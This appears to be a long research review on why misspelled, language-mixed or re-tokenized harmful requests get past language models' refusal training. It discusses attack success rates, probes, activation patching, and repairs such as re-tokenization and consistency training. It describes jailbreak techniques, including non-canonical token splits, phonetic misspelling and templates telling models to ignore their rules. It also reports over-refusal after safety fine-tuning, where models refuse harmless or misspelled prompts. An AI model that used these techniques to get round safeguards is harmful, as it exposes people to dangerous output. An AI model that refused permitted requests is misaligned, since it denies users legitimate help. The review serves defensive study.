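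The classifier missed more harmful requests when they were re-split. Since a classifier doesn't write responses that open with "I cannot", this suggests that re-splitting can weaken the recognition of harm itself, and not only a chat model's habit of refusing in the first few tokens, which is mostly what refusal training changes. However, a chat model may not recognize harm in the same way as a classifier.

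### Why meaning might carry over better than refusal

Geh and colleagues attribute the difference between understanding and refusal to the data at each stage of training. They describe pretraining data as massive, multilingual and full of typos and odd spacing, and post-training data as much smaller, heavily curated and well-behaved. On their account, a model learns during pretraining to understand a text under many of its possible tokenizations, but the safety training data is too limited and tidy to teach it to refuse under as many.

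It is less clear how models understand token sequences they have never seen. Geh and colleagues write in their slides that they don't know yet, and name misspellings as one possible explanation. For example, the toy tokenizer from earlier splits the typo "lwoer" into l + w + o + er·. If a model often sees such fragments where "lower" belongs, it can learn that they mean "lower". It may then be able to understand l + o + w + er· without having seen that split before.

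The account is plausible, but Geh and colleagues did not examine any safety data to support it. Li and colleagues later searched 30,000 alignment examples and found no deliberately fragmented prompts.

The small, tidy post-training data can't fully explain this, because ordinary SFT data is just as tidy and models trained on it still learn to answer re-split instructions fluently. Jain and colleagues saw something similar on programming tasks, where OLMo-2-7B's failure rate on re-split tasks fell early in pretraining and then dropped sharply at SFT.

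However, refusing a request requires more of a model than answering fluently. To answer fluently, it mainly has to recognize that its turn has begun, and researchers can re-split a request without changing the formatting tokens that mark this, as Ghosh and Jyothi did. The model also has to recover the harmful content to refuse, and re-splitting changes the tokens that carry that content.

The balance of the training data may make this worse. Safety prompts are a small minority in SFT data such as Olmo 3's, so the model learns to answer most prompts. If re-splitting weakens the evidence that a request is harmful, a model trained this way will probably answer it.

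An experiment with harmless words could test whether this weakness is specific to refusal. Researchers could fine-tune a model to answer in rhyme whenever a question is about penguins, then ask it about penguins with the word "penguin" split into different tokens than usual. If the rhymes disappeared while the answers stayed fluent and correct, that would suggest the weakness also affects other trained behaviours that depend on a question's content.

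The remedy depends on the explanation. Geh and colleagues argue that a full fix might require building safety into pretraining. If refusal depends on recognizing content, fine-tuning on text split into tokens in varied ways might be enough. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) found that such training made a small model more accurate on randomly split text, but the test did not measure refusal.

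Re-splitting also does not fully separate the effect of tokens from the effect of spelling. Llama-3.1-8B barely distinguished re-split words from misspelled ones, so refusal might weaken because the model processes the request as if it were misspelled. That would also fit the coverage explanation.

### Who can choose the tokens

The three chat models that Geh and colleagues tested all came out in 2024 and are small by current standards. Ghosh and Jyothi found that newer models such as Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B still lose accuracy on benchmark questions when the text is re-split, but benchmark accuracy doesn't show how well these models refuse. They also note that the safety result has been demonstrated only in English. *weird re tokenization symmetries and compression research* says its authors don't know whether frontier models show the same pattern.

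A more basic limit is that most users can't choose the tokens. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that hosted models typically accept only text and tokenize it out of the user's sight. If someone types "sloth" into a chat window, the tokenizer splits it into s + loth. A person can enter slot + h instead only with direct access to the model's input tokens, for example by running an open-weight model on their own computer.

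Unusual splits can still arise in a hosted model because models sometimes produce them in their own output. A model might write "keyboard" as key + board, for example, where the tokenizer would use a single token. The model then reads these tokens as it continues the response. A commenter on the LessWrong post reported that between 0% and 5% of output tokens were non-canonical, depending on the context. Whether this ever affects refusal is unknown.

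A service that accepts tokens directly can protect itself by re-tokenizing all input:

1. Convert the incoming tokens back into text.
2. Run the ordinary tokenizer on that text.
3. Give the model only the resulting canonical tokens.

If someone sends the tokens slot + h, the first step joins them into "sloth" and the second splits that into s + loth, so the sender's split has no effect.

Geh and colleagues say that this solves the problem completely only if converting between tokens and text loses no information, which is not true of most deployed models. In Gemma 2, for instance, two different tokens stand for the letter "q". Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such conflicting pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary, 121,995 in OLMo 2's and 309,862 in Llama 3's.

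Losing the choice of tokens seems a minor problem for ordinary prompts. Re-tokenizing replaces any "q" token with the one the tokenizer normally uses, and removing the sender's choice is the purpose of the defence. It matters more to developers who need to control individual tokens, for example for fine-tuning. Re-tokenizing also can't protect an open-weight model, because the person running it can skip the step.

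None of this affects misspelled requests, because a misspelled word has its own canonical tokenization. Converting the tokens of "lwoer" to text and back gives the same four tokens. A hosted model that accepts only text tokenizes every prompt canonically, so a misspelled request that gets past its refusal training does so with canonical tokens.

A spelling corrector could turn "lwoer" back into "lower", although it would have to guess the intended word. It would also restore both the spelling and the usual tokens, so if the model then refused, we couldn't tell whether the misspelling or the unusual tokens had weakened refusal.

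## Where misspelled requests stop triggering refusal inside Llama 3

Re-splitting correctly spelled text can't show how a model handles a real misspelling. Aswal and Jaiswal tested real misspellings in the April 2026 version of their paper on messages that mix Hindi and English. People writing such messages often spell words by sound, as in "skool" for "school". Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that tokenization is the root cause of the safety failures they found, and they examined the internals of Llama-3-8B to support this.

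### Mixed languages and misspelling

The test set has 460 harmful requests, each in three versions: English, a Hindi-English mix with standard spelling, and a similar mix with phonetic misspellings. Four chat models answered every version at six levels of randomness, which gives 2,760 responses for each model and version.

GPT-4o-mini judged separately whether each response was harmful and whether it was relevant to the request. It was also one of the four models tested, so it graded some of its own answers. Its harm ratings correlated well with those of human annotators in two checks (0.87 and 0.81), one of which covered responses to misspelled prompts. The relevance rate is missing when a model refuses nearly everything, which suggests that the rate excludes refusals.

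The table shows the attack success rate for each version, with the relevance rate in brackets.

| Model | English | Mixed | Mixed and misspelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% (100%) | 25% (99%) | 50% (99%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6% (99%) | 34% (98%) | 63% (95%) |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 24% (98%) | 65% (89%) | 55% (65%) |
| Mistral-7B | 68% (99%) | 74% (94%) | 68% (74%) |

For Llama, mixing the languages and misspelling the words each added about 28 percentage points. For GPT-4o-mini, mixing added 14 points and misspelling added 25. So mixing alone accounted for a large part of the increase. The tokenizer may contribute to that part too, since it probably breaks Hindi in Latin letters into many pieces, but mixing also changes the vocabulary and grammar of the whole sentence.

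In Gemma and Mistral, misspelling lowered the success rate, probably because the models understood the misspelled requests less well. Both gave many more off-topic answers to them. Mistral also already complied with most of the English requests, so there were few refusals for misspelling to remove.

The tokenization explanation is consistent with the results from these two models, because it applies only when the model still understands the request. But this condition makes the explanation harder to refute, because a rise in harmful answers supports it and the model's confusion can account for a fall. The relevance scores reduce this problem somewhat, because they measure confusion separately.

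Aswal and Jaiswal also combined the requests with four jailbreak templates, ready-made texts that tell a model to ignore its rules. Counting the requests without a template, they tested 20 combinations of model and template. Misspelling significantly raised the success rate in only two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, both without a template. With a template, these two models gave harmful answers at most 22% of the time in any version. The templates contained no misspellings, so they may have triggered refusals themselves.

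There is some evidence from a newer system, Google's Nano Banana Pro, which is based on Gemini 3 Pro. In a test of 110 requests for harmful images, the success rate was 45% in English, 48% with mixing and 65% with misspelling, so most of the increase came with misspelling. On Google's older Gemini 2.5 image model, the rate fell from 30% in English to 19% with mixing, then rose to 25% with misspelling.

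### Which words push the model towards refusing

To find out why Llama refused less often, Aswal and Jaiswal calculated attribution scores, which estimate how much each token of a prompt contributes to a particular response. They used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input, changes it gradually into the real prompt, and adds up how strongly the output reacts to each token along the way:

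aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt.

Here x is the real input, b is the blank input, and F measures how strongly the model favours a given response. Aswal and Jaiswal used a safe response, typically one that begins "I cannot provide", so a token with a high score pushes the model towards refusing.

In the English version of the main example, the three sensitive words had high scores at the input and in layers 1 and 8, and two of them still did in layer 16. In the mixed version, the sensitive words that stayed in English also kept high scores. In the misspelled version, the tokenizer split the sensitive words into several tokens with low scores, as the tokenization explanation predicts.

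However, Aswal and Jaiswal chose requests that succeeded at most 33% of the time in the mixed version and at least 50% of the time when misspelled. Attribution scores add up to the difference in F between the whole prompt and the blank input. If a model favours refusal less for a misspelled prompt, this total will usually be lower, whatever the reason. The selection therefore made some drop in the scores likely.

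Splitting a word into several tokens can also make its contribution look smaller than it is. Aswal and Jaiswal left tokens with scores between −0.2 and 0.2 out of their charts. Suppose a word has a score of 0.9 as one token, and a misspelling divides that score equally among five tokens. Each token would score 0.18 and be left out of the chart, although together they would contribute as much as before. Adding up the scores of all the word's tokens would make the comparison fairer.

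A third problem is that some of the changed words were translated rather than misspelled. In the main example, one sensitive word is in English in the mixed version but in Hindi in the misspelled one, and several harmless words also switch to Hindi. To illustrate the difference, "skool" is a misspelling of "school", while "vidyalaya" is the Hindi word for it. Both might break into unfamiliar tokens, but interpreting "vidyalaya" also depends on the model's training in Hindi. If many of the 460 requests contain such translations, the last column of the table includes some extra language mixing.

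In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in attribution without any deliberate misspelling. Mixing English with ten other languages raised the average attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 28% to 49% on one set of requests. In one Bengali example, three sensitive words stayed in English with their usual spelling, but their attribution scores still fell sharply, so fragmentation can't explain that drop.

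This comparison has a weakness that Aswal and Jaiswal avoided. Banerjee and colleagues calculated the scores for the model's actual response to each prompt, which was a refusal for the English prompt and a harmful answer for the mixed one. A word can matter a lot for a refusal and little for a harmful answer, so some of the drop may come from comparing different responses.

Attribution scores also only estimate what would happen if a word changed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that an attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions, and that gradient-based scores often fail this test. The direct check would be to correct the spelling of the sensitive word alone and see whether the model refuses again.

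Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with translation. In Mistral-7B, fully mixed Bengali-English requests succeeded 64% of the time. When they translated only the most toxic word in the English requests, the rate was 28%. When they translated less toxic words instead, the average over all ten languages was about 65%, compared with 72% for full mixing. They conclude that the words around a toxic word matter more for refusal than the toxic word itself.

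If misspelling works the same way as translation, an explanation that focuses on one fragmented key word leaves out much of the cause. But misspelling might work differently, because a translated word can be familiar to a model that knows the language, while a misspelled word may not be.

### Where a probe trained on English stops working

Aswal and Jaiswal also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, on each of Llama's 32 layers to separate harmful from harmless prompts in English. They then applied the probes to the misspelled mix. The probes were right about 99% of the time in layers 7 to 17 but only about 50% in layers 24 to 32, which is no better than guessing.

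The middle-layer result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fragmentation hides the harmful content. By layer 7, the model represents harmful misspelled prompts similarly enough to harmful English ones that the same probe works on both. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models can rebuild words from their pieces in the early layers.

The drop in the late layers, which Aswal and Jaiswal take as the point where the safety signal gets lost, is harder to interpret because a probe can fail on new text even when the signal is intact. Suppose a probe gives harmless English prompts a score of −1 and harmful ones +1, and separates them at 0. If the switch to mixed text adds 3 to every score, the harmless prompts get 2 and the harmful ones get 4. The probe now labels everything harmful and is right half the time, although a cutoff at 3 would still separate the two groups.

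Something similar happens between ordinary languages. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect, for example, whether a question rests on a false premise, then applied them to other languages. They did not test misspelled questions. In Llama models, the probes transferred poorly in the bottom layers, best in the middle layers and less well in the final ones. Shifting the activations by the average difference between two languages improved transfer, and a fitted linear map closed most of the remaining gap, which shows that much of the information was still there.

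Activations in late layers may differ between languages because those layers prepare the output in a particular language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found most of the language-specific activation patterns it identified in Llama 3.2 1B in the middle to late layers. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that in deeper layers, probes for question difficulty become more accurate within a language but transfer less well to other languages. Jain and colleagues also found that re-splits and typos moved OLMo-2-7B's activations further apart only in the last layer they examined.

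Aswal and Jaiswal moved their probe straight from English to the misspelled mix, so its failure could come from the change of language, the misspelling or both. Applying the same probe to the correctly spelled mix would help separate these causes. If it also dropped to 50% there, the late-layer failure would have little to do with spelling.

It is also unclear what the probe learned to detect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that such probes can rely on typical phrasing and alarming words. Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B were over 99% accurate on data similar to their training data. But when the researchers replaced the prompts' harmful content with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, the probes recognized only about 21% of the prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to at least 96% when the researchers also paraphrased these prompts.

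Alarming English words can't fully explain the 99% that Aswal and Jaiswal's probe reaches in the middle layers, because the misspelled mix changes many of those words. But a difference in sentence type could survive the change, so the probe might partly detect that someone is asking for a certain kind of advice, whether or not the advice is harmful.

Even a probe that did measure harm would not necessarily measure refusal. *HARC* (2026) measures harmfulness and refusal as two distinct directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, with harmfulness read at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal just after it. A model might therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

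*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, explains that the remedy depends on whether the model still recognizes harm in a request it fails to refuse. If it does, the link between recognition and refusal needs repair. If it doesn't, the model needs more or better safety data. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases. The researchers tried to distinguish them with a transferred probe, but they withdrew the result.

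### Teaching the later layers to treat both versions alike

Aswal and Jaiswal then tried to repair the model, which gives stronger evidence than a probe because it changes what the model does. They froze the layers up to 17, where the English probe worked well, and trained only the later ones. Each training example paired an English prompt with its misspelled mixed version. The training minimized

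L = α L_align + β L_distill,

where α and β set the weight of the two terms.

The alignment term, L_align, makes the later layers' activations for the misspelled prompt point in the same direction as those for the English one. The output-matching term, L_distill, compares the model's predictions for the next token:

L_distill = Σᵥ p_English(v) log [p_English(v) / p_misspelled(v)],

where v runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. The term is zero when both versions of the prompt lead to the same predictions, and it grows as they diverge. If the model would begin its answer to the English prompt with "I cannot", training makes the same opening more likely for the misspelled one. Nobody has to label any prompt as harmful or write a refusal. This makes it a form of consistency training, which trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the clean one.

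The table shows the results with each term alone and with both together.

| Training | Attack success rate | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 94% |
| Alignment only | 40% | 42% |
| Output matching only | 19% | 86% |
| Both | 22% | 91% |

Output matching accounted for nearly all of the safety improvement. Adding the alignment term kept the answers somewhat more relevant but made the model slightly less safe. The success rate without training is lower here than the 63% in the main experiment, so the figures from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

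Training with the alignment term alone made the English probe work again on misspelled prompts in the late layers, but the model still gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests. Restoring what the probe detects was therefore not enough to restore refusal. Aswal and Jaiswal suggest that the activations became similar in directions that the refusal mechanism doesn't use.

Output matching also restored the probe's accuracy in the late layers, although that term does not include activations. Aswal and Jaiswal take this as evidence that the late-layer difference causes the loss of refusal. But training a model to give the same outputs for two prompts is likely to make its late activations more similar too, so the probe's recovery could be a side effect of the repair.

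The repair kept the same tokenizer and froze the early layers, so the misspelled words still broke into the same pieces and the later layers received the same activations as before. Yet the later layers learned to refuse most of these requests. The activations must therefore have already contained enough information about the harmful content, but the later layers had lacked a computation that used it.

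The repair may also harm abilities that the relevance score doesn't measure. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, trained Llama-3-8B to respond to requests in other languages more as it does when it also sees the English version. With the English version as the only extra guidance, the average attack success rate fell from 21% to 7%, but accuracy fell from 48% to 30% on a multilingual knowledge test and from 56% to 16% on school arithmetic. Aswal and Jaiswal's method may do less damage because it freezes the early layers, but a high relevance rate on harmful requests doesn't show that the model is still good at arithmetic.

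### How strong is the case for tokenization as the root cause?

The best evidence that tokenization is responsible comes from Llama and GPT-4o-mini. Misspelling roughly doubled the success rate of the mixed requests in both models. Nearly all of their answers stayed relevant, so misreading can't explain the increase. The misspellings also split some sensitive words into smaller tokens. But the unfamiliar spelling itself could be the cause, and Aswal and Jaiswal didn't test this by changing how correctly spelled requests were split.

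The earlier formula for the tokenizer's share is (S − C) / (M − C). Llama's mixed version gives C = 34% and its misspelled version gives M = 63%, but the share can't be calculated because nobody measured S, the rate for the correctly spelled mix re-split to match the misspellings. If S were 41%, the tokenizer would account for about a quarter of the effect, and if S were 56%, about three quarters.

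Researchers could also compare misspellings that barely fragment the key word, like "llower" in the toy vocabulary, with ones that break it up, like "lwoer". If models stopped refusing only when the key word broke up, that would be good evidence that the tokens matter. The two kinds of misspelling would still differ in their letters, so researchers would need to test many words to average out that difference.

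The successful repair doesn't settle the question either, because similar training also works on correctly spelled requests in other languages. With their full method, which also tells the model to reason in English while it provides the guidance, Qin and colleagues lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B across ten languages from 21% to 2%. In Italian, which was not in the training data, it fell from 23% to 1%. The tokenizer splits some languages into more tokens than English, so it may have contributed there too. But the training would work just as well if the model had learned to refuse mostly in English.

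Aswal and Jaiswal also offer the coverage explanation, that safety training left out phonetic spelling. Their results support this better than the tokenization claim. A gap in coverage explains why Llama can understand the misspelled requests, why language mixing alone already weakens refusal, and why training the later layers helps even though the tokenizer still splits the words into fragments.

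## A search of alignment data for broken-up words, and a test of adding them

If misspelled requests get past refusal training because that training never covered them, the training data should contain few such prompts, and adding some should help. Li and colleagues tested both predictions on five open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In their account, which combines the tokenization and coverage explanations, byte-pair encoding breaks up the words that mark a request as harmful, and the safety data contains no prompts broken up this way.

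### No fragmented prompts in 30,000 examples

Li and colleagues searched 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets, the kind of data that developers use to teach refusals and other desired behaviour. They found no deliberately fragmented prompts. To check that their detector would have caught such prompts, they also tested it on a positive control, a set of examples known to contain them. The detector caught at least 99% of these at the levels of alteration that matter for getting past refusal.

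Finding none in 30,000 examples doesn't prove there are none. If the examples were a random sample, the true rate would be below about 3 in 30,000, or 0.01%, with 95% confidence. Even at that rate, the 110,295 safety prompts in Olmo 3's SFT data would include only about eleven fragmented ones, probably too few to teach the model much.

The result covers only deliberate fragmentation, so the datasets may still contain prompts with accidental typos. The positive control doesn't show how well the detector finds lighter alterations. The five models' developers may also have used safety data that isn't public.

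Both explanations predicted this result, because a dataset without fragmented prompts also lacks heavily misspelled ones. The search confirms that the gap exists, at least in public data, but it does not show whether the gap is harmful because the tokens are unfamiliar or because the spellings are.

### Which words matter

Li and colleagues altered safety-related words and other words in separate tests, and traced the disruption to the safety-related ones. This counts against the idea that a model refuses less because a message looks careless or hurried, since typos in other words would give the same impression.

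It also seems to conflict with the translation experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, in which the words around a toxic word mattered more than the toxic word itself. Both results could be right if translating a word leaves the cue to refuse mostly intact and misspelling it does not.

Like other misspelling experiments, these tests change letters and tokens together, so they show where the damage happens but not which change causes it.

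With altered spellings, the models stopped opening with a refusal for at least 80% of the requests they had refused before, but only 48% of these flipped refusals led to harmful output, with a range of 29% to 65% across models. Checking only the opening is therefore a poor substitute for reading the whole answer. Qi and colleagues showed that refusal training depends heavily on the first few tokens, but a model that doesn't open with "I cannot" may still decline later, or misread the request and give a useless reply.

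Li and colleagues also measured how well the gap used in the first-token test predicts the model's behaviour. They used the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The ROC-AUC was 0.84 for all models together but ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 across individual models, so the first token predicted behaviour very well in some models and weakly in others.

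### Where the refusal signal breaks down

To find out where in the models misspelling disrupts refusal, Li and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, explain it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
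2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones.
4. Check the answer. If it changes to "Paris", the copied activations carried enough information about the landmark to change it.

For refusal, the two prompts would be a correctly spelled request and its misspelled version. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying matters. Copying activations from the clean run into the misspelled one tests whether they are sufficient to restore refusal, while copying the other way tests whether intact activations at that place are necessary to maintain it. A positive result in one direction doesn't imply one in the other.

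Patching can also measure partial effects. Before a model turns its output into probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to track the difference between two logits, such as those for "Paris" and "Rome". For refusal, one could use

D = logit("I") − logit("Sure"),

where "I" would begin "I cannot". The share of refusal that a patch restores is then

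(D patched − D misspelled) / (D clean − D misspelled).

If D were 4 for the clean prompt, −2 for the misspelled one and 1 after patching, the patch would restore half of the difference. But D also rises if a patch damages the model in a way that merely makes "Sure" less likely, so the two logits are worth checking separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the metric and the way of altering the prompt can both change the conclusions.

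Misspelled prompts pose an extra problem because they usually have more tokens than the clean version. If one token has become four, it isn't obvious which should receive the saved activations. Ordinary words can cause the same problem. Lincroft and colleagues note that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The end of the prompt is easier to match because its formatting tokens are the same in the clean and misspelled versions.

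Using patching, Li and colleagues located the disrupted signal in roughly the last 30% of layers, or from about layer 23 onwards in a 32-layer model. That is close to layer 24, where Aswal and Jaiswal's English probe on Llama-3-8B stopped working (*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, 2025). Patching is stronger evidence than probing because it tests whether activations affect the output, while a probe only tests whether a classifier can read something from them.

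Even so, the damage may begin in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and favours "Prize". If random words replace the prompt, copying in only the later neuron's activation from the original prompt restores "Prize", even though the change was to the input words. This happens because that activation already contains the result of the early step.

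Similarly, clean activations from a late layer contain whatever the earlier layers computed about the correctly spelled word, so copying them could restore refusal even if the model had gone wrong much earlier. The patching result therefore fits two explanations. Fragmentation may disrupt how the early layers process the word, or the model may process the word correctly but fail to use the result later. Patching the altered word itself, layer by layer, would help distinguish these explanations, though the mismatch in tokens makes that harder.

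### Training on fragmented prompts

Li and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training on such prompts. Their experiment compared SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO) and included 68 combinations of conditions and 55 trained checkpoints.

They trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, write the new weights as

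W′ = W + (α/r) B A,

where W is an original weight matrix with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling factor. The number r is the rank, and a low rank limits how many independent changes the training can make. Li and colleagues used rank 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

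No DPO setting reliably closed the gap in the three model families where Li and colleagues had ruled out the size of the prompt pool as a confound. They counted a result as reliable only if it held across different pools of prompts and across random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training. Some settings may have worked in a single run, but a fix that depends on the seed is of little use to a developer.

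SFT on fragmented prompts closed the gap in three of the five families, but only by making the models refuse more harmless prompts too, which Li and colleagues call a global collapse.

Li and colleagues calibrated the attack success rates with three judges and found that the absolute rates could be off by 18 percentage points in either direction, so a reported rate of 25% could mean anything from 7% to 43%. The ranking of the settings stayed stable whichever judge they used. Comparisons between settings are therefore more reliable than claims that a particular setting brought harmful answers close to zero.

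### Selective repair or general refusal

A model can have a low attack success rate because it has learned to recognize misspelled harmful requests or because it refuses almost everything. Li and colleagues introduce a paired test, Conv-Benign, to tell these cases apart, and they present it as a candidate measure that is not yet established.

A paired test gives a model two versions of the same question, such as the harmless "How do I blow up a balloon?" and "How do I bolw up a baloon?" The model should answer both. The table shows how three possible effects of training would appear.

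| Effect of training | Misspelled harmful request | Correctly spelled harmless question | Misspelled harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective repair | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| The model treats misspelling as a sign of harm | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| General refusal | Refuses | Often refuses | Often refuses |

All three look equally good if a test includes only harmful requests. A test whose harmless questions are all spelled correctly would still miss a model that refuses anything misspelled, a serious problem for people who type badly or are still learning the language.

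SFT could produce either fault. If most misspelled prompts in the training data are paired with refusals, the model can reduce its training loss by treating misspelling as a reason to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to this kind of learning, in which a model learns to associate refusal with harmless cues in the harmful prompts in its safety data.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, found a similar problem with jailbreaks based on role-play and hypothetical stories. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 harmful prompts and kept the prompts that produced harmful answers only some of the time. Then they fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the hardest half of these, using its own safe responses as targets. Three safety classifiers judged the responses by majority vote. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

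| Training data | Harmful answers | Refusal of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts only | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts and harmless look-alikes, 1:1 | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Training on jailbreaks alone nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The same amount of LoRA training on plain harmless prompts had a much smaller effect on these refusals, so the jailbreak data caused most of the over-refusal. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data reversed more than half of the increase in refusals but lost a little of the safety gain. Misspellings might behave differently, but the results suggest that training on fragmented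 harmful prompts should also include fragmented harmless ones.

### What "necessary but not sufficient" means

Li and colleagues conclude that the missing data is necessary but not sufficient under the recipe they tested. The experiment directly supports "not sufficient", because they added fragmented prompts and no setting gave a stable, selective repair. Another recipe might still succeed with the same prompts.

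It is harder to show that fragmented prompts in safety training are necessary, because that would require ruling out every repair that works without them. A spelling corrector placed in front of the model doesn't need them, so the claim can at most apply to repairs to the model itself. Aswal and Jaiswal's repair fits the claim because their training also used misspelled prompts, though without written refusals. They didn't report a paired test on harmless prompts, so their model may also have become more cautious in general.

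The failure of adding fragmented prompts as a fix doesn't favour either of the two main explanations. These prompts contain both unfamiliar tokens and unfamiliar spellings, so they should help whichever of the two was missing from training. Since they didn't help selectively, the result suggests a problem with how the models learned from them.

One possible culprit is the low rank of the training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank 1 was enough to teach a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, with little loss of reasoning ability. Rank 16 therefore seems ample for ordinary refusal. But they didn't test jailbreaks, and learning to recognize harmful words under many misspellings may require more independent changes than learning to refuse clean requests. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the error left after training is at least

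C (1 − r/m),

where C is the error of a model that always predicts zero, r is the rank and m measures how many dimensions the new task effectively has. If m were 32, rank 16 would leave at least half of that error. Their analysis also shows that a rank higher than the task needs can damage existing abilities, so rank 16 could in principle be too low or too high.

LoRA also worked less well outside reasoning models. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman used it for refusal training on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, it did not balance safety and usefulness well. Li and colleagues' models may have been similarly hard to repair with LoRA. Repeating the training with their best settings at several ranks, and with all weights trainable, would test this.

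Too little data is a less likely explanation for the DPO failures in the three families where Li and colleagues had addressed pool size. It could still explain the failures in the other two, and a much larger set than any they tried might still help. For SFT, the mixture of data probably matters more than the amount. Adding fragmented harmful prompts with refusals would strengthen the misleading cue unless the data also included fragmented prompts that the model should answer.

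The training method could explain some of the DPO failures too. DPO rewards the model for widening the difference

ln π(y⁺ | x) − ln π(y⁻ | x),

where y⁺ is the preferred response to prompt x and y⁻ the rejected one. This difference can grow while both responses become less likely. Suppose the probability of a refusal falls from 50% to 40% and that of the rejected answer from 20% to 2%. The refusal is now 20 times as likely as the rejected answer instead of 2.5 times, so DPO counts this as progress. But all other responses together have gone from 30% to 58%, and some of them may be harmful.

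Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and found it even when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect is strongest when the model represents the preferred and rejected responses similarly, and removing such pairs from the data largely prevented the drop in refusals.

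This may have happened in Li and colleagues' DPO runs, and tracking the probability of the preferred refusals during training would show whether it did. It can't explain the SFT result, because SFT directly raises the probability of the desired response. The most likely cause of that result is that the models learned to refuse too broadly. The most direct test would be to add misspelled harmless prompts with normal answers to the training data, while keeping the rank and the harmful prompts the same.

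## Random typing noise, repeated attempts and missing keywords

Misspelled requests might get past refusal training for reasons that have little to do with the tokenizer. Any random disturbance might occasionally cause a model to comply, so a person who tries often enough may succeed by luck. A misspelled word might also no longer match the word the model learned to refuse. However, one recent study found that typos disturb a model's tokens much more than missing words do, which supports the tokenizer's role.

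### How much a typo disturbs the tokens

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared two kinds of noise on harmless text. They replaced random characters or deleted random words, raising the share affected in steps from zero to half. They tested 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists.

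To measure the disturbance, they counted the token changes needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one and divided by the length of the clean sequence. At a noise rate of 10%, the result was 0.66 to 0.86 for changed characters and 0.09 to 0.11 for deleted words, depending on the tokenizer. Changing characters disturbed the tokens about six to ten times as much as deleting words did.

That ratio exaggerates the effect of a single typo because it compares equal rates rather than equal numbers of edits. In a sentence of ten words and fifty letters, 10% noise means five changed letters but only one deleted word. Tao and colleagues report that each changed character disturbs 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and each deleted word 1.0 to 1.7, so one typo disturbs roughly two to three times as many tokens as one deletion.

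For the language models, they also measured how much the noise changed the prediction of the next token. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / m(v)] + ½ Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) / m(v)],

where p and q are the predictions after the clean and the noisy text, m is their average, and v runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the predictions are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. At 10% noise it averaged 0.30 for changed characters and 0.17 for deleted words.

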